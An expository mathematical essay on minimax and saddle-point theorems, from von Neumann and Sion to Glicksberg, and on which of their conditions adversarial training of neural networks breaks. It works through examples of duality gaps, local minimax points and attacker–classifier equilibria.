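Von Neumann's 1928 theorem guarantees a saddle point in mixed strategies for every finite zero-sum game. Even in these finite games, the sets of mixed strategies are infinite, since a player with just two pure strategies can mix them in infinitely many ways.

Nash found a short proof, which Raghavan reproduces. For a pair of mixed strategies (x, y), let gᵢ be the amount by which the minimiser could lower the payoff by switching to pure strategy i, or 0 if that switch would not lower it. Now shift some probability towards the strategies that would help:

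xᵢ ← (xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + … + gₘ).

The maximiser's strategy is adjusted in the same way, using the maximiser's possible gains. Together, the two adjustments form a continuous map from pairs of mixed strategies to pairs of mixed strategies. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At a pair that the map leaves unchanged, xᵢ(g₁ + … + gₘ) = gᵢ for every i.

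The payoff f(x, y) is an average over the pure strategies that x uses, so at least one of these does no better than the average. For that strategy, gᵢ is 0 but xᵢ is positive, so the sum g₁ + … + gₘ must be 0. The minimiser therefore cannot gain by switching to any pure strategy, and so cannot gain from a mixture of them. The same holds for the maximiser, so the pair (x, y) is a saddle point. The proof gives no method for finding this pair, but linear programming can be used to compute it.

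Sion (1958), in *On general minimax theorems*, proved a much more general result. Let X be the set of the minimiser's strategies and Y the set of the maximiser's. The min-max and max-min values are equal if

- X and Y are convex, and at least one of them is compact;
- for each y, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x;
- for each x, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. A function is quasi-convex if, for every number c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex functions, such as √|x|, are not convex. A function of one variable is quasi-convex if it never rises and then falls again. A lower semicontinuous function can jump down at a point but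 not up, so its value there is never above the limit of values nearby. A function f is quasi-concave if −f is quasi-convex, and upper semicontinuous if −f is lower semicontinuous.

Sion explains that earlier proofs either separated two convex sets with a hyperplane, which required genuine convexity, or used a fixed-point theorem, which required continuity. Sion assumed neither and instead used a result about how sets can cover a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

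A saddle point requires equal values and an optimal strategy for each player. Compactness and semicontinuity guarantee optimal strategies, even without convexity. If f is lower semicontinuous in x for each y, then so is the worst-case payoff sup_y f(x, y), and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. So the minimiser has an optimal strategy if X is compact, and by the same reasoning the maximiser has one if Y is compact. If both sets are compact, Sion's conditions guarantee a saddle point. If only one is, they guarantee equal values and an optimal strategy for the player whose set is compact.

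### Dropping one condition at a time

**Concavity.** Let f(x, y) = (x − y)², where the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is continuous and convex in x, and the strategy sets are compact and convex, but f is not quasi-concave in y when 0 < x < 1, as the theorem requires. If the minimiser chooses first, the best choice is x = 1/2, which gives a min-max value of 1/4. If the maximiser chooses first, the minimiser matches y and makes the payoff 0, so the max-min value is 0. Because the two values differ, the game has no pure saddle point.

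Only the maximiser needs to randomise to close this gap. By choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, the maximiser gets an expected payoff of at least 1/4 against every x. More generally, Raghavan states that if the payoff is continuous and convex in x, and both strategy sets are compact, the minimiser has a pure optimal strategy and the maximiser has an optimal mixture of at most n + 1 pure strategies, where n is the number of dimensions of x.

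**Convex strategy sets.** In matching pennies without randomisation, the payoff xy is linear in each variable, but each strategy set contains only −1 and 1, so it isn't convex. Allowing all the numbers in between makes the sets convex and closes the duality gap.

**Compactness.** Each player names a positive integer, and the player with the larger one wins 1 unit from the other. There is no saddle point in pure strategies, since either player could always name a larger number. There is none in mixed strategies either, because any probability distribution over the integers puts nearly all its weight below some number N, and an opponent who knows the distribution can name N and win almost every time. The min-max value over mixed strategies is therefore 1, and the max-min value is −1. The sets of mixed strategies are convex and the expected payoff is linear in each of them, but neither set is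 compact. If the maximiser could only name numbers up to 100, the minimiser would name 101 and always win, and the game would have a value of −1.

**Continuity.** Sion's own example shows that a failure of semicontinuity at a single point can open a gap between the min-max and max-min values. Both players again choose from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y is below 1/2, or if x = 1 and y is at least 1/2. Otherwise it is 1. Against any known y, the minimiser can get 0 by choosing 0 or 1, but no single x gives 0 against every y, so the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is 0. The only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity in y, and it fails only at x = 1, y = 1/2. If the payoff there were 1 instead of 0, the maximiser could choose y = 1/2 and get 1 against every x.

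This game does have a value in mixed strategies, which is 1/2. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game on the same square that has no value even in mixed strategies. Its payoff is

- −1 if x is greater than y by less than 1/2;
- 0 if x equals y or is greater by exactly 1/2;
- +1 otherwise.

The max-min value is 1/3. The maximiser can guarantee this expected payoff, but no more, by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. No other mixture can guarantee more either. If a mixture puts probability at least 1/3 on numbers below 1/2, the minimiser can answer with a number just below 1/2 and hold the payoff to 1/3 or arbitrarily close to it. If it puts less than 1/3 there, the minimiser can answer with 1, which loses only to numbers below 1/2.

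The minimiser can hold the payoff to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. No mixture does better. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the minimiser's number is below 1/2, at least 1/2 but below 1, and exactly 1. The maximiser can get a + b by answering with 1, at least c − a by answering with 0, and as close as desired to a − b + c by answering with a number just below 1/2. The average of these three amounts, with weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, is 3/7, so at least one of them is 3/7 or more. The min-max value is therefore 3/7, which exceeds the max-min value by 2/21 even when both players can randomise.

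### Saddle points without the conditions

A game can have a saddle point without satisfying Sion's conditions. If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), a global minimum of g and a global maximum of h form a saddle point, even if the functions have other local minima and maxima, because neither player's choice affects what is best for the other. Compactness is not necessary either. If f(x, y) = x² − y² and both players may choose any real number, (0, 0) is a saddle point. *A noncompact minimax theorem* (Ha, 1981) generalises Sion's theorem by relaxing the compactness condition.

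Ky Fan's 1952 theorem requires the payoff to be continuous in both variables together, whereas Sion's theorem sets continuity conditions on each variable separately. Raghavan describes a game on an infinite-dimensional ball where the payoff is the inner product of the two players' choices. Fan's theorem does not apply because the payoff is not jointly continuous in the topology that makes the ball compact, but the pair (0, 0) is still a saddle point.

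Some conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a saddle point. *A general saddle point theorem and its applications* (1992) provides one for functions on arbitrary domains. Calder's condition is that the two players' values are equal and each player has an optimal strategy. But checking this means solving both players' problems, which an existence theorem is supposed to make unnecessary. So when a complicated payoff, such as the loss of a neural network, fails a convexity condition, it may still be unclear whether a saddle point exists.

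### Mixed strategies and Glicksberg's theorem

Randomising removes the need for any convexity in the original game. If the minimiser draws x from a distribution μ and the maximiser independently draws y from a distribution ν, the expected payoff is

F(μ, ν) = ∫∫ f(x, y) dμ(x) dν(y).

This is linear in μ for fixed ν, and linear in ν for fixed μ, whatever the shape of f. A linear function is both convex and concave. The set of distributions is also convex, because a weighted average of two distributions is another distribution. We still need compactness and enough continuity.

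Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem shows that a zero-sum game with compact strategy sets has a value in mixed strategies if the payoff f is upper or lower semicontinuous in both variables together. If f is continuous, both players also have optimal mixed strategies, so the game has a saddle point in mixed strategies. If f is only upper semicontinuous, the maximiser has an optimal strategy, but the minimiser may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the value. Raghavan credits an earlier version of the theorem, for continuous payoffs, to Jean Ville, who published it in 1938.

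The payoff sin(x + y), with x and y each ranging from 0 to 2π, is continuous but has no pure saddle point. If either player draws a number uniformly from the interval, the expected payoff is 0 whatever the other does, so the two uniform distributions form a mixed saddle point. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the payoff is 0 along two boundary lines, which makes it neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. Changing the payoff to +1 on both lines, or to −1 on both, gives the game a value.

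Even when the payoff is smooth, both players may have to randomise over infinitely many pure strategies. Raghavan describes a construction by Glicksberg and Oliver Gross that starts with any two different distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, neither concentrated on finitely many points. It produces an infinitely differentiable payoff for which these two distributions are the only optimal strategies.

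Glicksberg's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. Sion's discontinuous game is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, but it has a saddle point in which each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

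## Which conditions adversarial training breaks

Sion's theorem would guarantee adversarial training a saddle point if the game met all of its conditions. For a neural network, only some of them hold:

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The set of attacks is convex and compact | Yes, for a finite training set and a box around each input |
| The set of weights is convex | Yes |
| The set of weights is compact | Only with a bound on the weights |
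| The loss is continuous | Yes for the usual training losses, no for the 0-1 loss |
| The loss is quasi-convex in the weights | No |
| The loss is quasi-concave in the perturbations | No |

### Unbounded weights

For a training set of n images, an attack y is a list of n perturbations, each from a closed box, so the attacker's set is compact and convex. The weights can be any real numbers, so their set is convex but not compact. Sion's theorem on when the min-max and max-min values are equal requires only one of the two sets to be compact. Unbounded weights alone therefore cannot cause a duality gap, but they can leave the defender without an optimal strategy.

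A saddle point can be missing even when the model has only one weight x, which multiplies its input. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with a positive label, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's output if the label is positive and minus the output if it is negative. For positive x, the worst perturbation is −0.5, which leaves a margin of x/2 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−x/2)). This loss approaches 0 as x grows but never reaches it. Both values of the game are 0, but there is no saddle point because a larger weight always lowers the loss. A neural network that classifies every perturbed training input correctly has the same problem, since multiplying its last layer by a number greater than 1 increases every margin.

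If x may not exceed some bound R, the defender chooses R, the attacker chooses −0.5, and this pair is a saddle point. A penalty on the squared size of the weights also works, because it eventually outweighs anything the defender could gain from larger weights, so the best weights lie in a bounded region. Neither the bound nor the penalty makes the loss convex in the weights or concave in the perturbations.

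### The loss as a function of the weights

Many networks use the function relu(t), which equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two relu hidden units can compute relu(z) − relu(−z), which equals z for every input z. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights but not the function. Halfway between the two lists, every weight is 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

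Suppose the training inputs are 1, with a positive label, and −1, with a negative label. Without an attack, the average logistic loss is 0.31 for both lists of weights and 0.69 at their midpoint. A quasi-convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't quasi-convex. With an attack budget of 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.47 at both ends and 0.69 at the midpoint, so it isn't quasi-convex either.

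This problem affects wider networks too. In a network with one hidden layer, the k hidden units can be ordered in k! ways without changing the function the network computes. Averaging the weights over all the orderings makes the hidden units identical, so together they act as a single unit. If the loss were quasi-convex, the averaged network would do at least as well as the original, and using more than one hidden unit would never help.

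This kind of symmetry does not by itself rule out a saddle point. The payoff (x² − 1)² − y² is not quasi-convex in x, but it has saddle points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The minimiser's two best choices are equally good against every y, just as two orderings of the same network's neurons are equally good against every attack. A saddle point may not exist when different good models are vulnerable to different attacks.

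### The loss as a function of the perturbations

Even logistic regression, which has no hidden units, violates the concavity condition. Its output is linear in the input, and the logistic loss is convex in the output, so the loss is convex in the perturbation. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. If the label c is 1 or −1 and x_j is the weight on pixel j, the worst perturbation of that pixel is −cε when x_j is positive and cε when it is negative. The fast gradient sign method finds this corner in one step.

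Sion's theorem requires the loss to be only quasi-concave in the perturbation, and logistic regression with a single training example satisfies this. The loss depends on the perturbation only through the margin and decreases as the margin grows, so the perturbations that cause at least a given loss form a convex set. With two examples, the condition fails. Suppose both have margin 1 and the attacker can change each margin by up to 0.5. Lowering one margin to 0.5 and raising the other to 1.5 gives an average loss of 0.34, whichever of the two is lowered. The midpoint of these two attacks leaves both examples unchanged and gives an average loss of only 0.31.

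Logistic regression can still have a saddle point. When the weight x_j is 0, changing pixel j has no effect on the loss, so every perturbation of that pixel is a best response. The attacker can choose an intermediate perturbation that gives the defender no reason to change x_j. Neural networks are not guaranteed to have a saddle point. A relu network's output is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so the loss is convex within each region, but it can have many separate peaks where regions meet.

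In *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a version of adversarial training in which the attacker adds the same perturbation to every input. They note that here, too, the loss is generally neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, so Sion's theorem does not apply and a saddle point may not exist.

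### The 0-1 loss

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. It jumps when a perturbation moves an input across the boundary between two classes. Sion's theorem requires the loss to be lower semicontinuous in the weights, which would make it 0 on the boundary, and upper semicontinuous in the perturbation, which would make it 1 there, so no rule for settling ties can satisfy both requirements.

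On a finite training set, both players still have optimal strategies. The average 0-1 loss takes only finitely many values, so some model achieves the defender's lowest worst-case loss and some attack achieves the attacker's highest guaranteed loss, even if the weights are unbounded. These two values may still differ. Gradient methods cannot reduce the 0-1 loss, because its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Training therefore uses a continuous loss, and the model with the lowest worst-case value of that loss need not have the highest robust accuracy.

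### Min-max points without saddle points

A min-max point can exist without convexity. If f is continuous and both strategy sets are compact, the worst-case loss φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) has a minimum. Any model x∗ that minimizes φ, paired with a worst-case attack on x∗, is a min-max point. Luo and colleagues derive this from Berge's maximum theorem, a result about the continuity of maxima.

If a network has bounded weights and a continuous loss, some choice of weights is at least as robust as any other, whether or not the game has a saddle point. The strategy sets don't need to be convex. For example, if an attacker may use only whole-number pixel values, the set of attacks is finite and not convex, but such a choice still exists. For this reason, Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) rely on min-max points to analyse games with nonconvex strategy sets in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of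 Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*.

By the same argument, there is a max-min point, which consists of an attack with the best guarantee for the attacker and a best model against it. A game can have both kinds of point but no saddle point. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, give the example

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy,

where x and y can be any real numbers. Unless x is 0, the maximiser can make the payoff as large as they like, so the minimiser must choose 0, and the min-max value is 0. If the maximiser goes first, their best choice is y = 0. The minimiser then answers with 1 or −1 and gets −1/4. The minimiser's safe choice, x = 0, is a local maximum of the payoff against y = 0. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this can't happen with a quadratic payoff on an unbounded space, where a saddle point exists whenever both a min-max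 point and a max-min point do. Quadratic examples can therefore give a misleading picture of neural networks.

A most robust model can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. Zhang and colleagues note that φ is typically nonconvex and can have kinks even where f is smooth. Even finding the worst attack on a given model is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

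### Local solutions

Because global solutions are so hard to find, researchers also study pairs that satisfy weaker conditions. At a local saddle point, neither player can gain by a small deviation. A first-order stationary pair satisfies an even weaker condition, which concerns only the slopes of the payoff. For every permitted x and y,

∇ₓf(x∗, y∗) · (x − x∗) ≥ 0 and ∇_y f(x∗, y∗) · (y − y∗) ≤ 0.

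If neither strategy is on the edge of its set, both gradients must be zero. On the edge, a gradient may be nonzero as long as following it would take the player out of the set. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) mentions the case of a perturbation that has reached the limit of its budget when a larger one would still increase the loss.

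Jin and colleagues argue that a local solution for adversarial training should also reflect the order of play. They define a local minimax point, which has two properties. First, y∗ is a local maximum of f(x∗, y). Second, for every sufficiently small radius r, x∗ is a local minimum of

g_r(x) = max f(x, y), with y within distance r of y∗.

At a local minimax point, the defender considers small changes to the model and expects the attacker to make a small adjustment in response. Jin and colleagues illustrate how this differs from a local saddle point with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². The pair (0, 0) is not a local saddle point, because the defender could lower the payoff by changing x while y stayed at 0. But the attacker would respond with y = 5x/2, which would raise the payoff to 5.25x², so the pair is a local minimax point.

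Every saddle point is a local saddle point, every local saddle point is a local minimax point, and, if f is smooth and neither strategy is on the edge of its set, every local minimax point is stationary. On compact convex sets with a smooth payoff, only two of the five kinds of solution always exist:

| Kind of pair | What the defender considers | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| **Saddle point** | Any change of model, with the attack fixed | No |
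| **Min-max point** | Any change of model, followed by the worst attack | Yes |
| **Local saddle point** | A small change, with the attack fixed | No |
| **Local minimax point** | A small change, followed by a small adjustment of the attack | No |
| **First-order stationary pair** | The slope of the payoff, with the attack fixed | Yes |

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, call the stationary pair a first-order Nash equilibrium and note that such pairs are exactly the fixed points of gradient descent-ascent. This explains why one always exists when the payoff is smooth and the permitted strategy pairs form a compact convex set. In each update, both players take a gradient step, and a player whose step leaves the permitted set moves to the nearest permitted strategy. The update is a continuous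 map from the set of permitted pairs to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some pair unchanged.

However, stationarity guarantees very little. To show that local minimax points may not exist, Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1. As in logistic regression, the payoff is convex in the attack, so the attacker's best choice is an endpoint. Against y = 1 the defender gains by raising x, but when x reaches 1, y = 1 is no longer a local maximum. By symmetry, the same happens at y = −1 as x falls to −1, so no local minimax point exists. The game has three stationary pairs, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in all three the attack is the least damaging one available. At (1, 1), for example, the payoff is −1, but the attacker could raise it to 3 by switching to y = −1.

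Both players can even be at their worst local choices. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the defender picks a number x and the attacker picks a label u between −5 and 5. The payoff is

½(x − u)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1).

Dong and colleagues analyse a smoothed version, but the point (0, 0) is stationary in both that version and the original. The payoff there is 0. When x = 0, the label 0 is the attacker's worst choice, and switching to 5 or −5 would raise the payoff to 12.5. The defender could also do better, since any small change in x lowers the payoff when u = 0.

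Conversely, a global min-max point need not be stationary. Jin and colleagues show this with f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, where x lies between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0, the two worst attacks are −π and π, and both give a payoff of 1. Moving x in either direction makes one of them more damaging, so x = 0 has the lowest worst-case payoff. But if the attack stays at π, the defender can lower the payoff by reducing x. If the defender keeps reducing x while the attacker makes only small adjustments, they end up at x = −1 with the attack at about 2.94. This is a local saddle point with a payoff of 0.39, but an attack near −3.34 would raise the payoff to 1.65, above the maximum of 1 at x = 0.

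Training can therefore appear complete by one standard but not by another. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) distinguishes game stationarity, which concerns the slopes of f for both players, from optimisation stationarity, which concerns the worst-case loss φ. Luo and colleagues caution that game stationarity may not match the aim of min-max problems because it does not directly address the worst response to x. φ is the relevant function for robustness.

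Stationary pairs can also be very hard to find. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms that learn about a smooth payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. It proves that, in the worst case, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables to find even an approximate stationary pair. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the problem is also PPAD-hard. If a polynomial-time algorithm existed for it, one would exist for every problem in the class PPAD, such as finding Nash equilibria in general finite games. Most researchers think that is unlikely.

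But if the payoff is concave in y, the number of queries needed to find a suitable local solution grows only polynomially, even if the payoff is not convex in x. Losing concavity in the attack therefore makes computation harder than losing convexity in the weights does. These are worst-case results, and particular games may be much easier. Dong and colleagues' method efficiently finds approximate stationary pairs when the payoff is smooth and meets other regularity conditions, but ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere.

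### A game with two local saddle points

A small example shows what can go wrong when only convexity in the model fails. Let

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² − (y − x)²,

with x and y both between −2 and 2. The payoff is smooth and concave in y, and both sets are compact and convex. Think of x as a model and y as an attack, which does the most damage when it matches the model. (The payoff can be negative, unlike most losses, but adding a constant would fix this without changing anyone's best response.)

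If the defender goes first, the attacker chooses y = x and the payoff is (x² − 1)². The min-max value is therefore 0, and the most robust models are x = 1 and x = −1.

If the attacker goes first, the best choice is y = 0. The payoff is then x⁴ − 3x² + 1, which the defender minimises by choosing x = ±√1.5 (about ±1.22), giving 2.25 − 4.5 + 1 = −1.25. The attacker can't guarantee as much with any other y. If y is positive, the defender can choose x = −√1.5 and get −1.25 − 2√1.5·y − y², which is lower. If y is negative, x = √1.5 lowers the payoff in the same way. The max-min value is therefore −1.25, so the duality gap is 1.25 and the game has no saddle point.

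It does have two local saddle points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At (1, 1), the attacker can't gain at all, because the payoff against x = 1 is −(y − 1)². If the attack stays at 1, the payoff for other models is

f(x, 1) = (x − 1)² · x(x + 2),

which is never negative when x is at least 0. So the defender can't gain by a small change, or even by a fairly large one. But between −2 and 0 the payoff is negative, and at x = −1.37 it falls to about −4.85. A defender moving gradually from 1 towards that point would first see the payoff rise to 0.35, so gradient descent with small steps would stay at x = 1.

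The payoffs at the most robust models and three attacks are:

| | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = −1** | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| **x = 1** | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Unlike global saddle points, these local ones are not interchangeable. Combining the model from (1, 1) with the attack from (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), where the payoff is −4 and the attacker could gain 4 by moving to y = 1. The proof of interchangeability requires x = 1 to be at least as good as x = −1 against the attack y = 1. A local saddle point only guarantees that the defender's choice is at least as good as nearby models, and x = −1 is not nearby.

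The same pair illustrates a transferred attack. The attack y = −1 is the worst one against the model x = −1. Reused against x = 1, it scores −4, although the true worst case is 0. Someone who tested x = 1 only with this attack would think the model far more robust than it is.

In this game, the two local saddle points have the same payoff only because of symmetry. Adding 0.1x to f moves them slightly and changes their payoffs to about 0.099 near (1, 1) and −0.101 near (−1, −1). Both are still local saddle points, but only the second is a min-max point. Training that settled at the first would produce a model that passes every local test but has a higher worst-case loss than necessary.

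Returning to the original game, the defender can close the duality gap by randomising. If the defender chooses √1.5 or −√1.5 with equal probability, the expected payoff is

0.25 − (y² + 1.5) = −1.25 − y²,

which is never above −1.25. The attacker can guarantee −1.25 by playing y = 0, so these strategies form a saddle point in which only the defender randomises. Each of the two models has a worst-case payoff of 0.25 on its own, which makes it less robust than x = 1 or x = −1. The mixture does better because a single attack can't match both models, but this works only if the attacker has to choose before learning which model the defender has drawn.

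## Whether the attacker and the classifier have an equilibrium

Published theorems seem to disagree about whether the game between attacker and classifier has an equilibrium. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is no duality gap if both players may randomise. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists. All three results cover the 0-1 loss, so the choice of loss does not explain the disagreement. The papers differ in which classifiers the defender may use, how the attacker may move the data, and whether the attacker is penalised for moving it. A data set with three distinct inputs is enough to show the effect of each difference.

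### Three points and two classifiers

In an example from Meunier and colleagues, inputs are numbers on a line. Half of the data lies at 0 and has a negative label. A quarter lies at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with positive labels. The attacker can move each example by up to 1.

The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier labels inputs below −1/2 "positive", and the right classifier labels inputs above 1/2 "positive". Without an attack, each misclassifies one of the outer points, for an error rate of 1/4. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can raise the error rate to 1. Against the left classifier, for example, the attacker swaps the data at −1 and 0, and the data at 1 is already misclassified. The min-max value is therefore 1.

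Suppose instead that the attacker has to choose first. Moving both outer points to 0 makes them errors for both classifiers. The middle point can fool the left classifier at −1 or the right classifier at 1, but no single destination fools both. With the outer points at 0, the error rates are:

| | Middle moves to −1 | Middle moves to 1 | Half moves each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left classifier** | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
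| **Right classifier** | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

If every point must have a single destination, the max-min value is 1/2. The first two columns have the same structure as matching pennies, and randomising closes the gap in the same way. An attacker who sends half of the middle data each way guarantees an error rate of at least 3/4, and a defender who tosses a coin to choose a classifier keeps it to at most 3/4, so these two strategies form a mixed saddle point.

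If the defender also has a third classifier that labels every example negative, that classifier's error rate is 1/2 under every attack. If the attacker moves both outer points to 0 and leaves the middle alone, all the data lies at 0 with half of it positive, so every classifier has an error rate of 1/2. The constant classifier and this attack therefore form a pure saddle point with value 1/2. Raising the right classifier's threshold from 1/2 to 3 has the same effect as adding the constant classifier, because the attacker can't move any example beyond 2. Tossing a coin helped in the original game only because the defender lacked a better deterministic classifier.

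### When the attacker pays for perturbing

Pinot and colleagues study two-class problems in which the classifier is the sign of any continuous function, and the attacker assigns each pair of input and label a single destination within distance ε of the input. They first describe an equilibrium they call trivial. Suppose, for example, that positive inputs are normally distributed around 1.5 and negative inputs around −1.5, both with standard deviation 1, the labels are equally common, and ε is 0.5. The best classifier labels inputs above 0 as positive. The attacker moves every positive example 0.5 to the left and every negative example 0.5 to the right, which raises the error rate from 6.7% to 15.9%. No attack can raise this classifier's error rate further. The two distributions are now centred on 1 and −1, so 0 is still the best boundary, and neither player can gain by deviating.

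Pinot and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the attacker perturbs every example, including those that are already misclassified and those too far from the boundary to cross it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff:

payoff = error rate − λ · penalty,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The mass penalty is the share of the data that the attacker moves, and the norm penalty is the average distance moved. The limit ε still applies. (Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as replacing that limit, but Pinot and colleagues' formula keeps both.)

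The attacker now moves an example only if the classifier labels it correctly and a permitted move would cause it to be misclassified. Under the mass penalty, any destination on the wrong side of the boundary is equally good. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves the example to the nearest point of the boundary, because the penalty grows with distance.

The defender's best response to an attack is to give each region the label that is most common there after the attack. In the example with two normal distributions, the original classifier labels the strip between 0 and 0.5 "positive". Before the attack, this strip contains 9.2% of the positive examples and 4.4% of the negative ones. The attacker moves all of these positive examples out but leaves the negative ones, which are already misclassified. The strip now contains only negative examples, so the defender should label it "negative".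 The same happens along any boundary, provided that both labels occur throughout the input space, as Pinot and colleagues assume. A classifier is therefore never a best response to the best attack on it, so there is no pure equilibrium.

This argument requires the classifier to have a boundary, and a classifier that labels every input "positive" has none. If "positive" is the more likely label at every input, the attacker gains nothing by moving examples and the defender gains nothing by changing this classifier, so the game has a pure equilibrium despite the penalty. The theorem as stated makes no exception for this case.

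In the three-point example, if the defender may use any deterministic classifier and the attacker is subject to the mass penalty with λ at most 1/2, the min-max value is still 1/2, because moving data gains the attacker nothing against the constant classifier. But if the attacker does nothing, the defender does better with the classifier that labels points "positive" when they are more than 1/2 away from 0, which makes no errors on unaltered data. An attacker who moves first can move the outer points to 0, for a payoff of 1/2 − λ/2. No attack guarantees more, because the two labels start out separate, so the attacker has to move at least as much data as the share of errors it makes unavoidable. The duality gap is therefore λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the two values are 0.5 and 0.45. There is no saddle point for any positive λ, but the gap shrinks to zero as λ does.

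Pinot and colleagues draw two conclusions that do not follow from their theorem. The first is that the min-max value always exceeds the max-min value. A game can lack an equilibrium even when the two values are equal, because a player may have no optimal strategy, as in the earlier example of naming a positive number. The second is that no deterministic classifier can be the most robust. If "most robust" means having the lowest worst-case payoff, the three-point game with a penalty is a counterexample, because no deterministic classifier does better than the constant one.

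### When both players may randomise

Pinot and colleagues left open whether their game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Meunier and colleagues answer this for the game without a penalty. Their defender chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and their attacker chooses a new distribution of the data. The attacker can't change labels or move anything by more than ε, but may split an example between several destinations.

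The set of attacked distributions is convex because the attacker can toss a coin for each example to choose between two permitted plans, without moving any example more than ε. If the attacker could not split the examples at a point, the set would not be convex in general. In the three-point example, averaging the plan that sends the middle to −1 with the plan that sends it to 1 gives a plan that sends half each way, which requires splitting.

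The set is also compact if distributions count as close when they give similar expectations for continuous bounded functions. Almost all of the original data lies in some bounded region, and the attacker can move each point at most ε, so almost all of the attacked data lies in a slightly larger bounded region, whichever attack is used. By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence of attacks then has a subsequence that converges to some distribution. This limit is also a permitted attack, because a limit of moves no longer than ε is no longer than ε.

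The expected loss is linear in the defender's distribution and in the attacker's. Meunier and colleagues assume the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, which the 0-1 loss satisfies if a tie counts as an error. A version of Ky Fan's minimax theorem then shows that there is no duality gap and that the attacker has an optimal strategy. Unlike Glicksberg's theorem, this version does not require the defender's strategy set to be compact.

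But the defender may have no optimal strategy. In the previous section's model with a single weight, a larger weight always lowered the logistic loss. A larger weight also lowers a bounded loss such as 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, and mixing several weights does not produce an optimum. Meunier and colleagues prove that an optimal mixture exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. The 0-1 loss is not lower semicontinuous when ties count as errors. Even without these conditions, the defender can get as close to the value of the game as desired.

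With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium always exists, because the adversarial risk is a continuous convex function of the probabilities assigned to them. Meunier and colleagues approximate the optimal probabilities by repeatedly attacking the current mixture and shifting probability away from the classifiers that do badly. If there are L classifiers, the loss is at most M, and each attack estimates the classifiers' losses under a worst attack to within δ, then after T rounds the adversarial risk of the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the minimum.

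They also show that the classifier does not need to be randomised if the loss is convex in the weights and the weights form a convex set. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, so we can infer little about the weights of a single network from an equilibrium over distributions. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) has a similar limitation. It proves that an equilibrium exists between a text generator and a classifier that screens for harmful inputs. The payoff is convex in one player's output distribution and concave in the other's, but not necessarily convex or concave in the weights of the networks that produce those distributions.

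### When any decision region is allowed

Pydi and Jog let the defender choose any measurable set of inputs to label "positive". With two classes, the 0-1 loss and inputs in a finite-dimensional space, they prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal and that both players have an optimal strategy.

If the two labels are equally common, the value has a simple formula. Pair every positive example with a negative one. If the two are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. Let D be the smallest possible share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. The attacker can then force an error rate of

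(1 − D)/2,

and some decision region holds the attacker to exactly that. In the three-point example all pairs are 1 apart and 2ε is 2, so D is 0 and the value is 1/2.

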